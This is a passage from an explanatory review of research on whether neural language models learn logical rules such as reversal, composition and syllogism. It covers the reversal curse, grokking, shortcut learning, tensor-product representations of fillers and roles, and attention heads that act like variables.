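They acknowledged that this test was unfair, because nothing in the training data showed that a relation could fail to be symmetric. So they added relations in which the same entity appeared in both positions, as in (e, r, f) and (f, r, g), but the reverse of a fact never appeared. The network still recognized only 14.85% of the held-out facts of this kind as non-symmetric. Similar evidence reduced the score for inversion from 87% to 17%.

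A network that ignored word order would score perfectly on the original symmetry test, since "Barack", "married" and "Michelle" are the same three items in either order. It would also wrongly accept "every dax is a wug" after reading "every wug is a dax". High precision on true conclusions is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a rule, unless the test also includes conclusions that don't follow.

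The network failed at negation in a different way. When Kassner and colleagues cut the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125, precision rose to 91%, because each pair of opposites now appeared often enough for the network to learn it. They then added attributes that had no opposites. For 38% of the facts with these attributes, the network was inclined to predict both the statement and its denial, which shows that it had learned which words are opposites without learning what "not" means.

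### Can text distinguish "and" from "or"?

Text may lack what a network needs to learn such words. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) used formal languages to study when form and meaning vary together closely enough for a model trained only on form to emulate meaning.

Whether a model can learn the difference between "and" and "or" from text alone depends on the text. Suppose a corpus consists of unrelated random formulas, such as "p and q" or "r or s". The two connectives occur in the same positions equally often, so no amount of this text could distinguish them. Now suppose that the writer makes several true statements about one situation, and that p and q are each true half the time. Whenever the writer states "p and q", p is true. When "p or q" is true, p is true in only two of the three possible cases. "Not p" will therefore sometimes appear alongside "p or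 q" but never alongside "p and q".

This difference depends on the writer being truthful. A writer who always lied would state "p or q" only when both were false, and would then also state "p". The liar's text would have the same statistics as an honest writer's text with "and" and "or" swapped. So what a network can learn about logical words from text depends on how people use them, and real writers mix true statements with lies, fiction and guesses.

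### The reversal curse

BERT's insensitivity to order is especially surprising compared with models that predict the next word. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that such models may be unable to reverse a fact at all. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued training the finished model) on new text about made-up celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others put the description first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne").

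| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

If a name had always come before its description in training, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one when given the description. Larger models did no better, and including facts about other celebrities in both orders during training didn't help. According to Berglund and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

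The pattern also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. The Llama-1 models showed the same gap without the privacy training that might have made GPT-4 decline to answer.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the problem is in how training stores the fact. Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning to predict B after A changes what the network stores about A, but nothing in that step rewards it for storing A under B.

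The training objective probably explains the contrast with BERT. BERT learns by filling in blanks anywhere in a sentence, so it is also trained to recover "Barack" from "married Michelle", whereas GPT-3 is trained only to predict what comes next. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversed task, GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80%, while Llama scored 0%. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points.

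Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, tried a simpler remedy, training models on each text both forward and backward while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks, but it works by giving the network practice in both directions rather than teaching it to derive one from the other.

For facts stored in the weights, the surface-form hypothesis predicted the result correctly. Word order determined what the model could answer, although both orders express the same fact. Neither kind of network had the right rule for reversal. The BERT trained on triples reversed relations that hold in only one direction, and GPT-3 failed to reverse statements even when the reversed version meant the same thing.

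### Composition after very long training

Kassner and colleagues improved composition from almost zero to a peak of 76% by giving the network richer facts. They sorted entities into groups of ten whose members were interchangeable. For example, every plane is faster than every car, every car is faster than every bike, and so every plane is faster than every bike. The facts also included which entities were in the same group. They concluded that a network can learn two-step rules when the facts have enough structure.

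However, a network can also get these answers without composition. Three groups produce 100 conclusions about planes and bikes, and about 90 of them were in the training data. If the held-out fact is that plane 3 is faster than bike 7, the training data probably included the facts that plane 3 is faster than about eight other bikes. The network can reasonably infer the held-out fact because bike 7 is in the same group as those bikes, without using any fact about cars.

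Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 basic facts about 2,000 entities, along with conclusions that combine two facts. For instance, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network had to give the final element, here 1964, immediately.

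After about 14,000 training steps, Wang and colleagues' network had memorized the training data but got at most 9.2% of the held-out conclusions right. They continued training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on held-out conclusions rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is known as grokking.

The proposed explanation is that composing facts takes less storage than memorizing conclusions when there are enough conclusions per basic fact. Let N be the number of basic facts and φ the number of conclusions in the training data per basic fact. Memorizing everything means storing (1 + φ)N facts. A network that composes has to store the basic facts and a second copy of those it uses as second steps, at most 2N in total. In the experiment above, φ was 7.2, so memorizing would mean storing 8.2N facts, compared with at most 2N for composing. Training includes a penalty on large weights,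 which gradually favors the solution that stores less. As the explanation predicts, a higher φ made generalization faster, while adding more entities at the same φ didn't.

The same calculation may explain why BERT failed at composition. Each of Kassner and colleagues' examples had two premises and one conclusion, and 90% of the conclusions were in the training data, so φ was only 0.45. Memorizing would require storing 1.45N facts, compared with about 1.5N for composing, since half the premises serve as second steps. Pressure to store fewer facts would therefore not have favored learning the rule.

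A high φ makes a weaker test of reasoning because it leaves few possible conclusions out of training. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the basic facts used to build the training conclusions allow about 19 two-step conclusions each. At φ = 18, where the network generalized almost at once, the training data therefore included roughly 95% of these conclusions, compared with about 38% at φ = 7.2.

### Facts that never took part in a conclusion

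Wang and colleagues also set aside 5% of the basic facts. The network learned these facts individually, but the training data contained no conclusions drawn from them. After two million training steps, the network still had not learned to combine them.

Suppose one training document states that every wug is a dax and another states that every dax is a fep, but neither fact is used to reach a conclusion anywhere in the training data. A network like this one would learn both facts and could combine other facts, but it couldn't make the subclass inference that every wug is a fep. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, it isn't systematic, because its ability to draw an inference depends on how the particular premises appeared in training.

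The reason seems to be where the network stores its facts. It looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and nothing in training pushes the network to copy a fact into the upper layers unless that fact has been used as a second step. When Wang and colleagues made layers share weights, so that both steps could use the same stored facts, the network generalized better to the facts it had learned in isolation.

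The results were different for comparison, where the basic facts gave the values of attributes, such as people's ages, and the network had to say which of two people was younger. After long training, it could also compare people whose ages had not been used in any training comparison. The network can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. This resembles the strategy of comparing stored ranks, which works for heights and ages but not for a branching class hierarchy. Success at comparison therefore doesn't show whether a network can follow a chain of classes in its weights.

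### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Fine-tuning and prompting can both give a model the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset was a hierarchy of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with invented words throughout. "Gruds are abmes" stood for "dogs are mammals", and "abmes are rony" for "mammals are warm-blooded". The researchers either fine-tuned the model on short articles stating such facts or put the articles in the prompt. They then compared the probabilities it gave to correct and incorrect statements, so it could not write out its reasoning.

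Models generally did better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had been fine-tuned on them. The difference was largest for Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, where the fine-tuned model scored near zero on reversed facts and the prompted model was almost always right. In the invented hierarchy, the prompted model also did better on reversals and on two-premise inferences, such as the one from gruds to rony.

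Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals in the hierarchy, unlike with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model used related facts to get these right. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds without reversing the first fact.

The other result concerns categories for which the articles gave only one fact, the parent category. The model had to infer everything else from the parent, as a reader does with a wug. Even with the articles in the prompt, it did little better than after fine-tuning, so most of its success elsewhere may have depended on having several related facts. But long prompts also hurt the model's performance, so it could have failed because it didn't find the right sentence among hundreds.

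Lampinen and colleagues combined prompting with fine-tuning. They had a model read the training documents in a prompt and write down what followed from them, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". They then fine-tuned on these inferences along with the original documents. The resulting model often did better than one given the documents in a prompt. The original model applied the rules while reading the prompt, and fine-tuning stored the conclusions. Someone who tested only the final model could easily mistake these stored conclusions for reasoning.

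Storing facts in the weights can work better than putting them in the prompt when there are very many facts. In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' attribute values, which the network had to work out from thousands of comparisons with other entities. After long training, their small transformer scored 99.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given the facts in the prompt, scored between 11% and 37%, where guessing gives 33%. Those models date from early 2024 and hadn't been trained at length on this one problem. Still, the result shows that weights can hold more than isolated facts.

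### Reasoning from premises or from statistics

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) argued in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* that training can teach a network to apply a rule to premises in the prompt. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 70,000 of the examples their software generated, each a small set of facts and rules with true-or-false questions. In one example, the premises include "Bob is big", "big people are rough" and "all rough people are green", and the question is whether Bob is green. Any statement that didn't follow from the premises counted as false.

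The network answered 99% of new problems correctly. When it was trained only on proofs of up to three steps, it still got 97.6% of the five-step problems right, but with training on proofs of up to two steps, it got only 37.2% right. Clark and colleagues also tested two sets of problems that people had written by hand. The network solved nearly all the questions in a well-known logic puzzle about birds that can't fly. On the most complicated of four electrical circuits, the version trained on the deepest proofs scored only 76.7% because it missed questions of a type that was very rare in its training data. A version trained on single steps scored 97.5% on the same circuit.

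In one check, Clark and colleagues took conclusions that the network had correctly called true and deleted a sentence that every proof needed. The answer should then have changed to "false", but in 19% of cases it remained "true". They claimed only that the network could imitate the inputs and outputs of a reasoner, and left open whether it was really reasoning.

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on problems with rules like "if smart and cautious, then sad", using up to 30 adjectives and proofs of up to six steps. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT's architecture was adequate for the task.

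They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems generated by one of two methods. One method picks rules and facts at random and then works out which statements are true. The other chooses which statements will be true and then picks rules and facts to fit. Either method can produce any problem in the set, so a model that had learned to reason should do equally well on both.

| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
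| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of problem together didn't solve the difficulty. The network did well on both, but when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the second method of generating problems so that statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

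The researchers traced part of the failure to the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more true answers. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the 80-rule problems that the first method generated. A network can therefore guess well by counting rules, without deduction. When they rebalanced most of the training data to remove this clue, accuracy on the other method's six-step problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

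Removing every such clue isn't feasible. The number of facts and the length of the rules also help predict the answer, and combinations of clues help more. For one combination of three clues, 99.1% of the answers were "true". Balancing that combination alone would require generating over 55 times as much data.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT hadn't learned to reason. Their conclusion is convincing for the network in the last row, whose accuracy was close to chance after two steps. It is less clear for the network in the second row, which got 99.3% of two-step problems and 90.4% of four-step problems right on data with different statistics. Counting rules can't explain those results. The network may have learned a procedure that works for a few steps and used statistical clues for longer proofs. Whatever it learned, its 95.5% accuracy on familiar six-step problems greatly overstated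 its ability.

Both studies also used networks that answer immediately, so neither tests what a model can learn to do with a chain of thought.

### Practice with many small languages

If any fixed set of problems has statistical shortcuts, changing the rules from task to task may prevent a network from relying on them. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated language. In each task, the network saw a few examples of instructions and their outputs, then had to carry out new instructions. Word meanings memorized from one task didn't help in the next, so the network had to learn to infer meanings from the examples and combine them.

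The language in the main test works like this:

- "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one.
- "Fep" repeats the previous color three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates the colors on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

To carry out "wif blicket dax kiki lug", you first work out "wif blicket dax" and then put "lug" in front, which gives blue, green, red, green. The researchers gave 14 examples from this language to 25 people and to the network, which had never encountered this set of rules. People got 80.7% of the new instructions right. The network, taken from the most systematic of ten training runs, averaged 82.4% when its answers were sampled according to their probabilities, and 100% when only its most probable answer was counted.

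The network resembled people partly because its training deliberately included typical human mistakes. But it combined words without any special machinery for symbols. It was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks need built-in structure to be systematic.

Similar practice made a large difference for separate networks trained on existing benchmarks. In one benchmark, the training data shows once what "jump" means, and the test includes instructions like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The same transformer failed on 99.27% of these instructions after ordinary training and on 0.22% after practice with changing word meanings. Even with this practice, the networks failed on every item that required longer outputs than those in training or new kinds of sentence structure. Lake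 and Baroni conclude that a network trained this way can handle new words and combinations if the task resembles those it has practiced.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would want the ability to extend to longer and more complex structures without further practice. The benchmark networks still fall short of that standard. The network in the color experiment did better, getting 77.8% of the longer outputs correct, compared with 72.5% for people. The choice of practice tasks may explain the difference between the networks.

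### From small networks to large ones

Failures in these experiments are weaker evidence than successes. A network trained from scratch that generalizes to held-out facts shows that ordinary training can produce the ability, but a failure may be due to the size of the network, the mix of facts or the length of training. For example, stopping Wang and colleagues' experiment after 14,000 steps would have wrongly suggested that transformers can't learn composition.

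Artificial data can be easier or harder to learn from than real text. Kassner and colleagues' facts illustrated one rule at a time, without the other clues that ordinary text gives about which entities belong together. The researchers also didn't systematically study how network size or the amount of data affected their results.

Pretraining may also change how large models learn. Griffiths and colleagues argue that it can give a network a bias toward rule-like solutions that the network didn't have before pretraining. An experiment by Clark and colleagues supports this. They replaced each word in their problems with a random word, using the same replacement every time, which preserved the logic but destroyed the grammar. After training, RoBERTa's accuracy was 83.3% on these problems, compared with 99.3% on the originals, so its knowledge of English had been helping it learn the task.

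Fine-tuning a large model on invented facts avoids the problem of size but gives up some control. The experimenter knows that the model has never read about Uriah Hawthorne, but not how many examples of the relevant rule it saw in pretraining. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments therefore show what a pretrained model does with new facts, but not how it acquired its rules. They also tested only one model, which was not trained to reason at length.

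More recent studies vary the rules. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) keeps the problem format fixed while adding "and", "or" and "every" to the logic, which separates the effect of richer rules from that of longer proofs. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two ways of learning on formal languages.

A more direct test would add a few thousand invented classes to the pretraining text of a full-size model. Each subclass link would appear in its own document, and the text would omit every conclusion that depends on certain links. The developers could then ask the model for the missing conclusions, both immediately and with a chain of thought, and would know exactly which conclusions the pretraining text contained.

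## What is found inside the networks

Researchers who have a model's weights can look beyond its answers and examine the vectors it computes and the attention heads, which are the units that move information between words.

### The binding problem

A common assumption about these vectors is that each one is a sum of vectors for separate concepts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this can't be the whole story. Addition ignores order, so

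e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs) = e(dogs) + e(chase) + e(cats)

and "cats chase dogs" would have the same vector as "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem: how does a network record which filler goes with which role?

The network could distinguish the two sentences by giving each combination its own concept, such as "cats-as-subject", but it would then need a vector for every word in every position. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to features like "John-as-agent" applies to this too.

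### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's tensor product representation, his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, solves the problem by multiplying each filler by its role before adding anything up. The version that McCoy and colleagues use is

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum adds the grids together. W and b, which are the same for every input, stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the size of the network's vectors.

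Suppose the vectors are:

- wug = (1, 2) and dax = (3, 0)
- subclass role = (1, 1) and superclass role = (1, −1)

Leaving out W and b, the two statements look like this, with a semicolon between the rows of each grid:

| Statement | Grid for wug | Grid for dax | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every wug is a dax | 1, 1; 2, 2 | 3, −3; 0, 0 | 4, −2; 2, 2 |
| Every dax is a wug | 1, −1; 2, −2 | 3, 3; 0, 0 | 4, 2; 2, −2 |

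Plain addition would give (4, 2) for both statements, but the two grids are different. To read the subclass back out of the first grid, multiply each row by the subclass role, add up the products, and divide by 2, the squared length of the role vector:

- Row 1: (4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) / 2 = 1
- Row 2: (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 2 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is wug. The same calculation with the superclass role gives (3, 0), which is dax. The calculation works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so the other filler cancels out. Roles at other angles need a slightly different calculation, but you can still recover the fillers exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

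Storing two premises in one vector requires more roles. If "every wug is a dax" and "every dax is a fep" used the same two roles, their sum would equal the sum for "every wug is a fep" and "every dax is a dax". The roles therefore have to be more specific, such as "subclass in the first premise".

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Nobody builds this formula into a language model. McCoy and colleagues test whether networks end up with something like it anyway, using a method called DISCOVER:

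1. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles are for a set of inputs.
2. They train the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They replace the network's vectors with the formula's and count how often the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

They first tried the method on small networks that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the network still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in all ten training runs. When every letter had the same role, the method failed, as it should for a task that depends on order. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbors also worked less well, although this version had 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't explain the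 success.

The version with a single role worked fairly well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically. The order of the input doesn't matter for sorting, so those networks could do the task without representing that order.

The researchers then studied seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They guessed that a model's vector for the period at the end of a sentence would summarize the sentence. To test this, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that one vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect, both from the models' vectors and from the formula's.

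With more complicated sentences, the formula's vectors worked better than the model's own. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the separate network reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have the formula's structure plus some noise.

### Why reading a fact off a network isn't enough

The experiment with periods shows that the information is in the language model, but a separate network was trained to read it. As with any probe, the language model itself might never use the information.

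If a network's internal state consists of two numbers, x and y, and its output is 3x, a probe can learn to read y perfectly even though y has no effect on the output. You can tell by changing the numbers, since adding 10 to y leaves the output the same, while adding 1 to x raises it by 3.

A probe can also draw inferences itself. If a vector contains "every wug is a dax" and "every dax is a fep", a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to infer that every wug is a fep, even if the network does not. Researchers therefore often prefer very simple probes.

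Causal interventions address this, though some are much more informative than others. Replacing all of a network's vectors for one sentence with its vectors for another will change the answer, but this is almost the same as typing in the other sentence. In a better intervention, researchers change only one element and predict the exact new answer. Even then, an edit can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so a failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one.

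### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the language model itself had to use the formula's vectors. They gave GPT-OSS-20B six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of grammatical change, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They replaced the model's vectors for every word of the problem, at all 25 layers, with the formula's vectors, and the model then generated its answer from these.

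The roles were specific to each task. In a syllogism, for example, one was "the adjective modifying the predicate noun in the second premise". The formula also assumed that each word's vector contains that word and all the words before it, each in its own role.

With its own vectors, the model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passive sentences and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. Replacing the vectors lowered accuracy most in arithmetic, by 2.4 percentage points. The 76% is low partly because the prompt made the model answer immediately. The same model was almost always right on Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms, where it could reason first.

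The formula for a syllogism only adds up contributions from separate words, so it cannot store a conclusion that depends on both premises together. The model must therefore be combining the premises when it reads these vectors to write its answer. DISCOVER doesn't describe that step.

### Editing one part of a thought

The formula also predicts how to edit a vector. To move a filler from one role to another, you subtract the old pair and add the new one:

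E′ = E − W(f ⊗ r_old) + W(f ⊗ r_new)

For example, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a sentence like "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and moved "polite" from the object to the subject inside the model. The model then carried out its task as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists." Edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time. When the researchers changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 inside the model, its answer went from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked about as often. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

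Perhaps these edits only change the order of the words. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian shifts the word from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should work on the other.

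Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence they were meant for. On the other kind, they worked at most 7% of the time when the sentences contained phrases like "behind the librarian", but up to 61% of the time when the sentences contained relative clauses like "who advises the ambassador". So the model represents grammatical roles, but word order seems to matter too.

To check whether the formula had memorized a separate vector for each pair of filler and role, the researchers fitted it again with some pairs left out, such as a certain noun in a certain position. If the network's vectors had no shared structure, the formula would place the missing fillers correctly only by chance, or half the time when there were two. On the problems used to tune the method, it was right 94% of the time for syllogisms, almost always for code and grammar, and only 43% of the time for arithmetic.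 These results rule out memorization for most tasks, but the evidence for reusable numbers is much weaker.

### What the formula leaves open

The researchers chose the roles, which for syllogisms were the sentence each word was in and its function there. A good fit shows that the formula captures the information the model uses, but the formula may also draw distinctions that the model ignores. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to show only that some such formula fits, not that they have found the exact one. The successful edits reduce the concern by showing that the model responds to at least some of the roles.

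"Subject of the first premise" and "subject of the second premise" are also separate roles in this scheme, so the method doesn't test whether the model represents being a subject the same way in both premises. The results with missing pairs do suggest that a word such as "painters" contributes the same filler vector wherever it appears. Transitive inference needs this kind of stable element.

The pairs were missing only from the formula's training data. GPT-OSS-20B's own training text presumably contained those words in many different positions. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could develop well-structured vectors for the combinations in its training data and still fail on new ones, which would explain why many networks generalize poorly despite having structured vectors.

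The most important gap is between representing a structure and applying a rule to it. A model could record perfectly which noun is the subject of which premise and still choose whichever conclusion sounds most plausible. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished bird feather without explaining how feathers grow. They think networks are approximately symbolic, and that the departures from exact symbols might be useful for language, which mixes rules and statistics.

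### Heads that track variables

To find out how a model processes structure, researchers look for the parts that do the processing. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns like this:

- lamp fork lamp
- tree shoe tree
- cup hill …

The answer is "cup", because each line follows the pattern ABA. Other problems used the pattern ABB, which would make the answer "hill". The real problems used randomly chosen words, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. It got 95% right. Psychologists have used the same kind of pattern to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

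Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads, which work one after another:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the last word of each complete line with the words before it. If it matches the first word, they mark it as A, and if it matches the second, as B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, use the marks on the earlier lines to predict whether A or B comes next.
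3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, look up which word is A or B in the unfinished line and copy it to the output.

The evidence comes mainly from an experiment that copied the output of individual heads from a run on one kind of prompt into a run on another. For example, "lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp" end in the same word, but "lamp" is A in the first and B in the second. If a head carried only the word "lamp", copying its output would change nothing. Copying the output of heads in the first two groups pushed the model toward the answer that the other pattern would give.

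Switching heads off supported the same conclusion. As the researchers disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them to have the same effect.

The model could in principle have used a simpler mechanism, the ordinary induction heads that language models are known to have. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. Because they copy literally, they can't complete a pattern made of new words. Yang and colleagues found almost no overlap between induction heads and the symbolic ones, with a correlation of 0.13 between the scores for the two roles.

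This is the clearest case of symbol-like processing in a large model that I know of, because the model converts words to variables, works with the variables, and converts them back. But the variables aren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups also contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest these traces might explain some content effects. The task is also very simple. Transitivity requires noticing that a word occurs twice, but it also requires chaining premises, and these problems have no premises to chain.

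### Tags that link words

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a more direct form of binding. Suppose a model is given a prompt in which Alice is friendly and Bob is tall. On their account, the model adds one tag to its vectors for "Alice" and "friendly" and a different tag to its vectors for "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it finds the description whose tag matches Bob's.

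The model adds these tags, whereas Smolensky's method multiplies roles. Adding works here because each word keeps its own vector at its own place in the text. If the model added all four words and their tags into a single vector, the binding problem would return, because nothing would show which tag belonged to which word.

According to the summary in Wu, Geiger and Millière's *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), the tags appeared in every sufficiently large model from two families, Pythia and LLaMA, and tags taken from one task also worked in another. You would expect this from a general mechanism, since a tag specific to one kind of sentence would not work elsewhere.

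Unlike the variables in a computer program, which are either the same or different, the tags can be more or less similar. Feng and Steinhardt found that blends of two valid tags often work as tags, while randomly chosen vectors don't. They also found that a model has trouble telling apart tags that are close together, so it could confuse two bindings even though it has a general method for keeping them separate.

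### Following a chain of variables

Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to follow chains of variables in short programs. Given the lines

b = 8, q = b, z = q

the network had to say that z is 8. The chains had up to four steps, and each program had 16 such lines, many of them irrelevant. This is close to following a chain of subclasses.

The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 56% because it used a shortcut, answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. The way the researchers generated programs made this a good guess, particularly for long chains. Much later, accuracy rose to over 99.9%, whichever line the answer was on.

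To see how the final network worked, the researchers copied each program and changed its starting number, for example from 8 to 5. They then moved internal vectors from the changed program's run into the original's, one place at a time. If the answer changed to 5, that place was carrying the value. For most programs, the value moved from line to line along the chain, roughly between layers 6 and 9. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately.

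The vectors also encoded names and values in separate parts. Swapping only the part encoding the number changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the part encoding the variable's name did so 87% of the time.

But when the answer was on the first line, the network usually still used the shortcut, and its first layers copied that number straight to the end of the program without following the chain. It used the slower method only when the shortcut would have been wrong. So a network with nearly perfect accuracy was using two methods, one of which relied on a guess about how people write programs that happened to be right.

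This result covers only problems whose premises come in order, because each line could refer only to variables that earlier lines had defined. The signal also faded in the later steps of the longest chains, so the account of those steps is incomplete.

A large model can also mix the two methods when it uses facts stored in its weights. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it was combining two facts, because a memorized association with Dallas would be unlikely to produce that answer. But they also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

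### Syllogisms by elimination

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the mechanism behind the simplest syllogism. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, prompts of the form:

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are …

They counted an answer as right if the model gave C a higher probability than B. The circuit they found doesn't look much like an application of transitivity:

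1. The words "A are" were followed by B earlier, so the network starts out favoring B.
2. Some heads register that B has occurred twice.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where C now wins.

The network arrives at C largely by ruling out B. Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction rather than the systematic use of inference rules.

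I think this is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem. The invalid argument "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are …" also repeats B, so a network that only suppressed the repeated term would complete both this and the valid argument with C. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on 15 forms of syllogism, but all were valid, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circuit responds to validity.

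GPT-2 Medium wasn't good at syllogisms. Its accuracy was 67% on the form above, where guessing would give 50%, and ranged from 4% to 84% on the others. On the four forms where accuracy was at least 60%, disabling the circuit's heads lowered performance, and the model did as well with only those heads working. On the form that goes from "no fep is a blick" and "every wug is a fep" to "no wug is a blick", the model's accuracy was 59%, and the circuit alone wasn't enough to match that.

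The researchers then replaced the letters with words. With true premises, such as "all men are humans" and "all humans are mortal", the circuit was still necessary and sufficient. With false ones, such as "all people are blond", it was necessary but no longer sufficient. Kim and colleagues suspect interference from beliefs stored in other heads. However, disabling those heads should have helped if they only interfered, so the result suggests that some of them contributed to the right answer.

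Their other test is more convincing. The choice between B and C shouldn't depend on what A is, so they replaced A. This made almost no difference on average in problems that used letters, but in problems that used words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by about three times its original size. The effect varied a lot between problems, but something about the particular words was clearly affecting the result.

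Newer small models do better. Llama-3.2-1B solved every problem written with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. It had a similar pattern of suppression, so its success with letters doesn't show that it uses a better method than GPT-2 Medium.

### When training favors a shortcut

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked why some networks develop variables and others don't. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, then intervened by subtracting the average vector for one role and adding the average vector for the other. They measured how often this made a network switch to the other pattern's answer, which should happen nearly every time if the network uses roles.

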